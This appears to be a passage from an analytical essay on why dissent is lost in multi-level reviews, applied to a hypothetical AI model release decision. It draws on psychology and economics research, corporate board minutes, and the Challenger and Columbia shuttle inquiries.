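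Psychologists disagree about why people hold back bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked people to give test-takers their results, and found that people were slower to deliver bad results only if they thought they were visible to the test-taker. This suggests that messengers worry about how they look. But *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which nobody was watching. Researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, and people who found them sent on more of those with good news than those with bad news. The difference appeared only for important messages, and not in Madrid.

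None of this evidence closely resembles a safety review. A delay of seconds won't affect a release decision, and Glenn Lester had no power over the people who kept quiet. The Decision Lab adds that the effect appears only when the news matters personally to the listener. If that holds at work, the evaluators should find it easier to tell a colleague in accounts about the untested patch than to tell the executive who promised customers a release date.

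For a 2003 article on employee silence, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them in a bad light. Forty interviews can show that the experience is common, but the 85% figure doesn't measure how often people stayed silent. Someone who had raised 99 concerns and withheld one would count towards it. The interviews also depend on memory and cannot show whether the bosses already knew about the problem.

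Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani had surveyed a larger group in 1986, more than 300 employees in eight ranks of a public utility. According to The Decision Lab's summary, people distorted messages less if they saw their supervisor as trustworthy and supportive, and more if they were unsure of their own role. That uncertainty could easily affect a review chain, where an internal reviewer may not know whether reporting someone else's objection is part of the job. These results also rely on what people said about their own honesty.

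### Biased project reports

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2007 study of software projects by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the study found that 56 experienced project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

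*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), an academic journal article, describes the work more cautiously. Keil and his colleagues explain there that the work grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and the sample of 56 managers, that the 60% applies to high-risk projects, and that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. The magazine article, which Keil co-wrote for executives, left out all of these caveats. This omission is an example of uncertainty absorption in the literature on misreporting itself, and it occurred even though Keil knew the study well.

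A status report can be wrong even if the manager who wrote it is honest. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes error, a manager's mistake about how the project is going, from bias, the slant the manager then adds when reporting. A project might be in serious trouble while its manager sincerely thinks it has moderate problems and reports that it is on track. Even if the manager reported moderate problems, the executive would still underestimate the trouble.

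In a survey of 91 information-systems professionals working on government projects, Anandasivam and Premm found more bias on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that project managers were less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. One interviewee said that telling an executive to stop such a project would be "career suicide".

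It is unclear how far these results apply to safety reviews. Project managers report on their own work, and according to the same article, employees are less likely to report a problem if they feel responsible for it. An evaluator who breaks a colleague's safeguard, by contrast, has done well by finding the fault. The lead author is more like the project manager, because she has already put her name to a conclusion.

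### Whether managers can correct for rosy reports

Experienced managers know all this, so they may read "effective" as "probably all right" and "low" as "moderate". If so, optimism at lower levels of review would do little harm, because senior managers would allow for it.

The software figures, though rough, suggest that reports vary too much for a manager to correct them all with the same discount. If 60% of reports are biased and optimism is twice as common as pessimism, then out of 100 reports about 40 are too optimistic, 20 are too pessimistic and 40 are accurate. A manager who marks them all down improves at most the 40 optimistic ones and makes the other 60 worse. Discounting also can't restore what a report leaves out. A chief executive who distrusts the word "effective" would distrust it just as much if all ten evaluators had agreed, so she still doesn't know that two of them object,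 who they are or what they found.

Informal contacts are more promising, because a conversation with one of the objectors could answer all her questions. Downs thought top officials needed extra channels that skip the middle levels, even if these looked inefficient, to check how distorted the official reports were. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly advises executives to ask people at several levels before they believe a status report. The advice is sensible, but the article doesn't compare executives who follow it with executives who don't.

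Its account of HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website that failed at its launch in October 2013, shows that warnings can reach some decision-makers and not others. Outside consultants had warned of many of the problems in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials were briefed on their report in April. Yet some lawmakers said that Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. The officials who heard the warning can't blame the reporting chain for what followed. Auditors told the same researchers that executives often played down or ignored their reports on troubled projects. Betts argued that leaders treat intelligence warnings in much the same way. Concerns can also be softened when they are passed on informally, as Thiokol's were when William Lucas heard about them before the Challenger launch.

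Closer checking can make reports less candid. Keil and colleagues studied nine computing projects in one American state, where an oversight board audited large projects and could cut off their funding. They interviewed 95 people, some more than once. On some projects, staff thought the audits were unfair and became guarded in their reports. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the staff more guarded still. Nine projects are too few to show how common this is, and the interviews can't show how much misreporting there would have been without audits. But the interviews are direct evidence that closer scrutiny doesn't always bring out the truth.

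Fulk and Mani's result about trust suggests that the chief executive would learn more by asking a friendly question than by ordering an audit, but she would still have to ask the right people. The recommendation doesn't identify the objectors, so if she asks one evaluator at random whether the patch worries anyone, she has a one-in-five chance of picking an objector.

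## Why reviewers may show agreement they do not feel

Even if the chief executive happens to ask one of the two objectors, that reviewer may tell her he is happy with the patch. He could do this without being timid or confused. Economists have built models in which a reviewer who reasons correctly does best by agreeing with other people, or by appearing to. How far these models apply to a review chain depends on how well it fits their assumptions. But if some of the models do apply, friendlier meetings and more careful summaries won't be enough, because reviewers will still have good reasons to show agreement.

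### What a second reviewer adds

The economic case for levels of approval goes back to Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They assumed that anyone who judges projects will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones, and asked how an organisation's structure changes the mix of errors. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with what they called a polyarchy, where any one decision-maker can approve it.

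Suppose a reviewer working alone approves 30% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones:

| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 80% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 9% | 64% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can approve | 51% | 96% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve, one copies the other | 30% | 80% |

Requiring a second independent approval cuts the share of unsafe models that get through by more than two thirds. It also raises the share of safe models the company holds back from 20% to 36%. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile if an unsafe release could do great harm.

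Copying the first reviewer cancels the benefit of the second review, just as reading only a summary does. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently the other half, 19.5% of unsafe models get through. An executive who only counts signatures can't tell how often the second reviewer copied, so she may believe that 9% of unsafe models get through when the true rate is 30%.

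Laziness could explain the copying. But a conscientious reviewer with evidence of his own may copy too.

### Following earlier verdicts

An information cascade is a run of identical verdicts in which later judges follow earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people will start one even if they place no value on conformity.

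Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and reviewers judge it one after another. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. The reviewers care only about being right, and a reviewer who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with his own test.

The first reviewer has only her own test to go on, so the next reviewer can infer its result from her verdict. He then knows two results, hers and his own. If the results agree, he gives the same verdict she did. If they conflict, they cancel out, and he follows his own test.

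Now suppose both of them approve, and the third reviewer's test indicates danger. He knows of two results in favour and one against, all equally reliable, so the model is still 70% likely to be safe and he approves. He would have approved whatever his test showed, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from his verdict and faces the same choice he did, as does every reviewer after that.

If the model is unsafe, the first two reviewers both wrongly approve it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both rightly refuse it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). In the remaining 42% of cases they split, their results cancel out, and the third reviewer starts afresh. The chance that the chain eventually settles on the wrong verdict is therefore

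0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

Adding reviewers to the chain doesn't lower this figure. A chain of any length does about as well as a majority vote among five reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts. That majority would be wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with about 5% for fifteen such reviewers. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a reviewer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Under that rule, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 24.7%, because some reviewers copy after seeing only one verdict.

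The chief executive sees the approvals but not how the reviewers reached them. Ten approvals from independent reviewers would make it 99.98% likely that the model is safe. If the later reviewers simply followed the first two, the ten approvals reflect only two tests, and the model is about 84% likely to be safe. If a chain of fifteen reviewers wrongly approves an unsafe model in this way, about nine of the thirteen who followed the first two will have had test results that pointed to danger (13 × 0.7 = 9.1).

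A chain of reviewers can be wrong more often when the first is slightly better than the rest. If her test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the next reviewer no longer treats conflicting results as a tie. He follows her, as does everyone after him, so the whole chain is wrong whenever she is, which is 29% of the time and almost double the earlier figure. The lead author of an assessment could easily have this effect, because the people above her assume that she knows the evidence a little better than they do.

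Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of an academic paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that two journals have rejected it leans towards rejection too, and only rejections can pile up because one acceptance ends the search. In a safety review that any reviewer can stop, only approvals can pile up. If each reviewer's test is right 70% of the time, an unsafe model gets past the first two reviewers 9% of the time. In a cascade, the third and fourth reviewers then add no protection, because they follow the earlier approvals whatever their own tests show. Four reviewers who each relied on their own test would let the model through less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%). This assumes that reviewers mind a needless delay as much as an unsafe release. Reviewers who feared an unsafe release much more would follow earlier approvals less readily.

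Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea by paying people to guess which of two urns was being drawn from. Each person saw a private draw, heard the earlier guesses and then announced a guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also ran a version that rewarded people for matching others, as some real proceedings do. They found substantial cascades in that version too.

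These experiments limited what people could tell one another, whereas a reviewer at a company can ask a colleague what her test showed. In the 1992 model, people who can see earlier evidence as well as earlier verdicts eventually correct a run of mistaken verdicts, because contrary results keep adding up. Cascades are also fragile, because someone whose own test is right more than about 84% of the time would trust it over two earlier approvals. The evaluators who broke the safeguard might well be that accurate. Cascades therefore seem most likely near the top of a review chain, where people see signatures and a page of conclusions.

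A reviewer in a cascade sincerely thinks approval is the better bet, so he isn't hiding any disagreement, just as the three internal reviewers who never pooled their facts weren't. To learn about the danger, the chief executive would have to ask the reviewer what his own test had shown.

### The united front

A group presents a united front when its members agree in public but disagree in private. In *On Committees of Experts* (2005), Visser and Swank explained this by assuming that experts also want to look competent.

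In the simplest version, two experts decide whether to go ahead with a project. Each is either competent or not, and doesn't know which. A competent expert always reads the evidence correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than chance. They compare their readings in private and vote. Outsiders, whose good opinion they want, then judge them without ever learning whether the decision was right.

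Two competent experts always agree in this model, so an open disagreement proves that at least one is incompetent. Suppose outsiders initially give each expert a 50% chance of being competent. A quarter of committees then have two competent experts and always agree, while the rest agree half the time by luck. Outsiders will raise their estimate for each expert to 60% if they learn that the two agreed, and lower it to 33% if they learn that the two disagreed.

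Even the expert who was right loses when a disagreement is disclosed, because outsiders can't tell which expert that was. So once the committee has decided, both experts have a reason to say they favoured the decision all along. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." They also cite a finding that only 8% of votes on policy directives in the Fed's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

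The outsiders in the model know that every committee will claim to agree, so they ignore the claim, but they can't tell which committees are divided. A chief executive who had read the paper would give no weight to the sentence "the team agrees", but she still wouldn't know that two of her evaluators object.

Experts who must deliberate in public may simply argue in private first. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that a committee required to publish transcripts will hold private meetings beforehand, and they look for evidence of this at the Federal Reserve. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites other theoretical work in which transparency backfires because it encourages conformity.

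The model fits a review chain imperfectly because its committee makes the decision and the outsiders only form opinions of the members, whereas in a review chain the outsider is the chief executive, who makes the decision herself. If the two evaluators hide their objection from her, they help bring about the release they oppose, so they have to weigh their reputations against the outcome. The united front is therefore more plausible if they think the release is certain anyway.

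The assumption that competent experts always agree is also unrealistic. If competent experts read the evidence correctly only 80% of the time, outsiders would put each expert's chance of being competent at 54% after an agreement and 45% after a disagreement, so the experts would gain much less by hiding a disagreement. A company that expects good evaluators to differ over a patch therefore gives them less reason to feign agreement. Visser and Swank acknowledge that some experts want a different reputation. An academic adviser may want to be known as an independent thinker, and a department's representative may want to show colleagues that he voted as they asked. An evaluator whose job is to find faults may also gain standing by objecting.

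Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that an expert who wants to look accurate typically won't report exactly what she saw, even if the truth will come out later. Suppose everyone thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe, and an evaluator's test, which is right 70% of the time, indicates danger. The chance that the model is unsafe rises from 10% to about 21%. The model is still much more likely to be safe than unsafe, so an evaluator who expects people to check her verdict against events will say "safe", and the chief executive won't hear that the risk has doubled.

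Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the united-front model on 282 people, most of them economics or business students. Half formed two-person committees, and the other half evaluated the members' ability. In some sessions, members earned more if the evaluators rated them highly. When members told the evaluators how confident they were in the committee's decision, those whose pay depended on ratings chose "very confident" 71% of the time, compared with 28% for those whose pay did not. The first group's statements also revealed less about whether the two members had received conflicting evidence. Members overstated their confidence to the evaluators, but in private chats with each other they misreported their own evidence less than 1% of the time.

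Other predictions of the model failed. In the model, committees concerned about their reputation can approve a risky project on split evidence, because going ahead suggests that the members agreed. In the laboratory, committees with ratings at stake did this no more often than the others. Evaluators also gave higher ratings to members who sounded confident, although in theory they should have ignored expressions of confidence. *Committees of Experts in the Lab*, an earlier version of the study, found only limited evidence that members consciously formed united fronts. The experiment is good evidence that people exaggerate their confidence when their reputations are at stake, but weaker evidence that they arrange to do so together.

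### Reporting what the boss already thinks

A reviewer who works alone may still have a reason to hide a disagreement. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed how an ordinary pay system can lead subordinates to tell their boss what she already believes.

The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss wants to estimate a number. Her employee can estimate it better than she can, but only if he works at it, so she wants to reward careful work. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than the two of them know, she can judge his estimate only by how close it is to her own.

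Suppose an evaluator's tests suggest a 10% risk of serious harm, and he learns from a remark in a staff meeting that the chief executive thinks it is about 2%. If she will judge his work by comparing his figure with hers, it is in his interest to report something in between, say 5%. Even if she suspects this, she can't tell how much of the 5% comes from his tests and how much from her own opinion.

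In this model, even an employee who isn't a flatterer by nature has a reason to agree with the boss, because the company has to reward effort and can judge it only against the boss's opinion. Stronger rewards bring more effort but less honesty, and Prendergast concludes that some firms do better without incentive pay, because their workers then stay honest. The model also predicts more centralised decision-making, as one would expect if employees' advice partly repeats what the boss already thinks.

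The model could also explain Leana's result on leaders who state a preference early, but it assumes that nobody can check the answer. Anyone can rerun the 60 long conversations and count how many beat the safeguard, so an evaluator who reported 3 instead of 9 would risk being caught. His opinion that the patch is too narrow is much harder to check. If the model is right, people will shade their judgements much more than their test results, so a chief executive who asks only for judgements will get the less reliable part of what they know.

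### When the boss would rather not know

All these models assume that the person at the top wants the truth. She may not.

Suppose serious harm would cost the company $100 million and a month's delay would cost $10 million. If the chief executive hears the objection and concludes that the risk of harm is 8%, the expected loss from releasing now is $8 million, so she still releases. Hearing the objection has gained her nothing, and if harm follows, investigators will find that someone warned her. If she concludes that the risk is 30%, she delays and saves the company an expected $20 million. She would like to hear only objections strong enough to change her decision, but she can't tell which those are before she hears them.

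An executive who expects to release the model whatever happens, or who would personally bear the consequences of a delay but not of any harm the model causes, has even less reason to ask whether reviewers disagree. She can suppress disagreement by telling her staff to come back when they agree, without ordering anyone to keep quiet.

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) describes a board that did almost exactly this. The study uses a year of detailed minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. At one company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about assumptions that would dramatically change its financial reports. The directors had to choose between two sets of assumptions, but they refused and told the parties to agree on one set and bring it back for approval. The directors decided the matter themselves only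 after several months, when they had no choice left.

These directors knew about the disagreement. They may have had a reasonable motive for sending it back, since non-experts are poorly placed to judge between experts. But if the parties had done as the board asked, the next paper would have contained one set of assumptions, and a new reader would have had no reason to suspect a dispute. According to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say clearly which one it preferred. In 99% of cases, the board saw only one option.

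Withholding information from a boss doesn't always work. Another company's chief executive regularly gave the board figures on its operating performance. The figures got so bad that he stopped reporting them. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and he left. People notice a missing regular figure more easily than a missing objection they never expected.

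### How rarely boards vote no

The same minutes show that directors seldom openly oppose a chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. Their 2011 working paper splits this figure into 0.9% of cases in which the board voted against the proposal and about 1.5% in which it accepted only part of it. On business matters, the combined figure was 1%. Directors also nearly always voted the same way as one another.

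The minutes contain some evidence that directors hide their doubts, although these figures do not prove it. Directors often disagreed before votes, and in many cases those in the minority voted with the majority even though the discussion had plainly not persuaded them.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two companies whose boards wanted large cuts to the chief executive's proposed annual budget. One board demanded a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget unchanged. Someone who saw only the second board's vote would have thought the directors liked the budget.

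But rare dissent doesn't prove that directors were hiding disagreement. Many of the items were routine, such as approving the minutes of an earlier meeting or choosing someone to chair the current one, and directors had no good reason to oppose them. A chief executive who knows the directors well will also drop or change proposals they would reject before bringing them to a vote. The boards were also active, and in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or declined to vote fully in line with the chief executive.

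The directors heard one another's objections, and so did the chief executive, who attended nearly every meeting. A unanimous vote could hide those objections from a government minister who read only the result, but not from anyone who had been at the meeting. In a review chain, the person who decides is more like the minister, because they see the result without having heard the discussion.

The sample is small, and the directors were political appointees who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, so they may have had less reason to fight than directors elsewhere. The minutes also leave out what directors and chief executives said to each other between meetings. To measure concealment, a researcher would have to compare each vote with what the directors privately thought. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that votes and private views differed in "many cases", but they don't give a number.

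## The Space Shuttle reviews before Challenger and Columbia

Two public inquiries into NASA's space shuttle compared what engineers had thought before a few decisions with what senior officials had heard. Investigators questioned both groups and read the papers that had passed between them. The inquiries followed two accidents that each killed a crew of seven. Challenger broke up soon after launch in January 1986, on the shuttle's 25th flight. Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003, after 87 flights without a major accident.

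### The flight readiness review

Before every launch, NASA held a flight readiness review to certify that each part of the shuttle was fit to fly. The review had four levels. A hearing chart published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists seven separate reviews for the booster rockets within those levels. Four of the seven took place at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

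| Review | Chair in January 1986 |
|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol, the contractor (Level IV) | A senior vice-president |
| Rocket motor project, Marshall (Level III) | Lawrence Wear, project manager |
| Booster project, Marshall (Level III) | Lawrence Mulloy, project manager |
| Shuttle projects office, Marshall (Level III) | Stanley Reinartz, manager |
| Marshall centre board | William Lucas, centre director |
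| Shuttle programme, Johnson Space Center (Level II) | Arnold Aldrich, programme manager |
| NASA headquarters (Level I) | Jesse Moore, associate administrator for space flight |

The contractor began by certifying in writing that its hardware was ready. Higher-level managers endorsed the certificate and briefed the next level. The Level I meeting took place about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch. Senior officials encouraged people to report any new problem to this team, so people could still raise late objections.

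The Level I meeting for Challenger's last flight took place on 15 January. According to the chart, nobody had raised concerns about the O-rings in the booster joints. The Commission found no mention of them in "several inches of paper" from the whole chain of reviews.

### What happened to the O-ring problem on the way up

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected the gas to touch the rings at all. The Commission traced what engineers and project managers learned about the damage and what they told Level I:

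| Date | What people at lower levels knew | What reached Level I |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | Nothing at the next flight's review |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first failed | A waiver, which headquarters official Michael Weeks signed in March 1983 |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | A "technical issue", with advice to accept some erosion |
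| January 1985 | Soot had blown past a ring on the coldest launch so far | One chart that did not mention temperature |
| June 1985 | A ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | The failure and a proposed cure, but not that the latest model had predicted at most 0.070 inches |
| August 1985 | The full history of the damage | A detailed briefing that advised NASA to keep flying |
| January 1986 | The problem was still unsolved | Nothing in the readiness review |

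The January 1985 case shows most clearly how a warning weakened as it moved up through the reviews. Thiokol's engineers wrote that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the rings. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis that included this point to the shuttle projects office. Nine days later, Marshall gave Level I one page describing the risk as acceptable, partly because the second ring would back up the first, which it called "redundancy". NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup two years earlier.

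After the June 1985 discovery, Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve or explain the problem before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He testified that a constraint only required him to show, at each readiness review, that the latest damage fell within past experience. NASA's rules also required him to report the constraint to Level II, but Aldrich and Moore did not know about it or the waivers, and the Commission could not find either in any briefing paper.

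By December, Marshall wanted old problems listed as closed. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he and Wear had rejected the proposal, but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's review. That explanation is incomplete at best, because the entry marking the problem closed dates from 23 January, eight days after the Level I meeting. The only earlier entry, from December, recorded that Thiokol's request had arrived.

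The August 1985 briefing at headquarters is harder to reconcile with the idea that senior managers were uninformed. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall listed every case of damage. They described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical" and wanted faster work on a solution, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. None of their listed conclusions dealt with cold weather, although Thiokol had tested the rubber in June. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the rubber kept contact with the metal as the gap widened, but at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

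Some of Thiokol's engineers were much more worried than the briefing suggested. On 31 July, Roger Boisjoly had warned the company's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure in the wrong joint could kill people. Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

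### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties overnight. Thiokol's engineers raised their concern with Marshall in a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., but two managers on the call understood it differently. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, took it as advice to delay and proposed telling Aldrich and inviting Lucas to the next call. Reinartz thought he had heard only questions that needed looking into.

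The second call began at 8:45 p.m. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Mulloy replied that such a limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that he was "appalled" but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty.

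Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its motors were ready, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't. When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster, a vice-president, conceded that the cold was a concern but said that the data were inconclusive and recommended launch.

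Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, still wanted to stop the launch. After the call he gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons: the O-rings, ice on the pad, and rough seas that were keeping the recovery ships from their stations. Around 11:30 p.m. the two NASA managers telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships and, briefly, the ice, but did not mention the O-rings.

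The launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they, like Aldrich and Moore, had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission concluded that if the decision-makers had known all the facts, "it is highly unlikely that they would have decided to launch".

### Vaughan's rival explanation

The Commission put much of the blame on managers' conduct. It described a "propensity" at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer.

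The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this picture in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, so nobody needed to hide anything. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) cites her work and describes how it happened. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. That damage became part of the "experience base", so similar damage on the next flight seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. Slightly worse damage then expanded the experience base. Several flights without damage might follow each one with damage, and people judged each launch separately.

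Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains why senior officials did not see what the damage meant. People divide up the work, files grow too thick to read, and formal categories determine what people report. The evidence from the Challenger inquiry includes examples of each. On launch morning, an ice crew measured about 8 degrees Fahrenheit on part of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperature. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Managers Broke Oldest Rule in the Book*, Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly list of open problems to Houston, where the shuttle programme had its offices, and that copy went to an engineer in an unrelated division. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it and no anomaly reports reached his office.

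The Commission's and Vaughan's accounts conflict most sharply over why Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell Aldrich about the argument with Thiokol. The Commission saw this as another example of Marshall's habit of containing problems. Mulloy's own explanation, which is similar to Vaughan's, implies that he followed procedure. He said that Thiokol now recommended launch and no launch rule forbade it, so this was "a Level III issue that had been resolved".

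Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident better than it fits the last night. In early 1985 Thiokol's engineers described the damage as "not desirable but is acceptable", and nobody had to suppress an objection to pass that judgement up the chain. On that last night, however, Lovingood thought that Aldrich should know, though he worked in the same office as Reinartz and under the same rules. Mulloy's silence about the launch constraint also broke a written rule, so he was not simply following procedure.

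Aldrich and Moore were uninformed in both accounts, but each account calls for a different remedy. If managers at Marshall withheld bad news, NASA could give engineers a way around them. If everyone had come to regard erosion as normal, engineers reporting directly to headquarters in early 1985 would mostly have offered reassurance.

### How far "we were not told" excuses senior managers

Saying "we were not told" also suits senior managers because it shifts the blame to their subordinates. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning Signals Were Lost* reported that NASA's top managers all testified that they would have stopped the flight had they known of or understood any one of three warnings. As with Lucas, this was easy to say after the accident.

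The top managers' defence is sound for the night before the launch. Reinartz and Mulloy confirmed to the Commission that they had not told Aldrich about Thiokol's objections. There is also some reason to believe that the top managers would have stopped the launch had they known, since even Hardy, who thought Thiokol's reasoning was poor, would not launch against the contractor's advice.

The defence is much weaker for the history of O-ring damage. The Commission found that the August 1985 briefing gave Level I enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight. Its account does not list who attended, so Moore may have known less than his office did. Aldrich had a better excuse, as headquarters and Marshall had, by his testimony, dealt with each other directly that summer, bypassing him. But when he checked the old review papers, he found several mentions of the erosion, each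 a sentence or two long. Both offices knew that the rings were eroding, but did not know how cold affected them or how alarmed some engineers were.

Another warning did reach Aldrich before the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice from the pad might damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran the company's shuttle division from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. At the nine o'clock meeting on launch morning, one of them told Aldrich that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing that the ice posed a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and that Rockwell had not asked him to stop. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and he went ahead with the launch.

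The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and could not conclude that it was a recommendation against launch, but it still considered the decision to launch questionable. Rockwell's representatives were in direct contact with Aldrich, yet their objection was much weaker by the time he understood it, so fewer levels of review would not have helped. The episode casts some doubt on the claim that officials would have stopped for any safety warning, because they heard this one and launched about two and a half hours later.

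Donald Slayton, one of the first American astronauts, defended the managers by saying they had to delegate. He told the Los Angeles Times that if NASA sent every detail to the top, it would launch once every ten years. Simon makes the same argument for filtering, and on that basis Aldrich would be excused for not knowing the depth of erosion on each ring. But it is a weak defense of Reinartz and Mulloy, who were already on the telephone to Aldrich about ships and ice. They could have told him in one sentence that Thiokol had first advised against launching and that its engineers had argued for hours.

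### Columbia and the missing pictures

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. It was larger than any they had seen, and they could not tell what damage it had done, so several wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

NASA engineers or managers asked for such images three times, according to a part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report carried by Spaceflight Now. It also lists at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. Programme managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the Defense Department because it had not gone through "proper channels". They told the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the foam strike, to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain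 how. The board noted that this was circular, because managers wanted proof that the foam had endangered the shuttle and only the pictures could have supplied it. In 1986, Lund had also been expected to prove danger rather than safety.

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made decisions during the flight. At its meeting on 21 January, she said there was not much anyone could do about the foam, so it was "not really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in whether NASA had been right to keep flying after a foam strike the previous October. She later wrote to her superior that the reasoning behind that decision "was lousy then and still is". She was partly concerned about the schedule, because a serious foam problem would delay the next launch, which she was due to help manage. Ham therefore already doubted NASA's reasoning about foam, so that concern was not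 hidden from her.

The engineers' doubts dropped out of the review in two steps. The Debris Assessment Team had estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the piece of foam was 400 times larger than anything the model had been tested on. The team reported that this analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but the response to its requests had demoralised it, and it left out a slide about the need for better pictures. The manager who received the presentation thought the analysis was rigorous, and he left the uncertainties and assumptions out of his short spoken summary for Ham's team.

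When Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers present did not speak up. The Board thought they were intimidated by her position and the conclusions she had already reached, and that they lacked numbers to support their worry. The engineers had signed off on the Crater analysis although they had trouble understanding it, and still wanted the pictures. Safety representatives attended the meetings but only listened and agreed.

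Columbia is a less clear case of concealed disagreement than Challenger, and only just counts as one. Thiokol's engineers had said that the Challenger launch should wait, whereas the Debris Assessment Team had not concluded that Columbia was in danger. The team thought nobody could know without pictures of the shuttle, while managers thought they already knew. Managers had heard that people wanted pictures, but they did not understand how strongly the engineers felt or how weak the reassuring analysis was.

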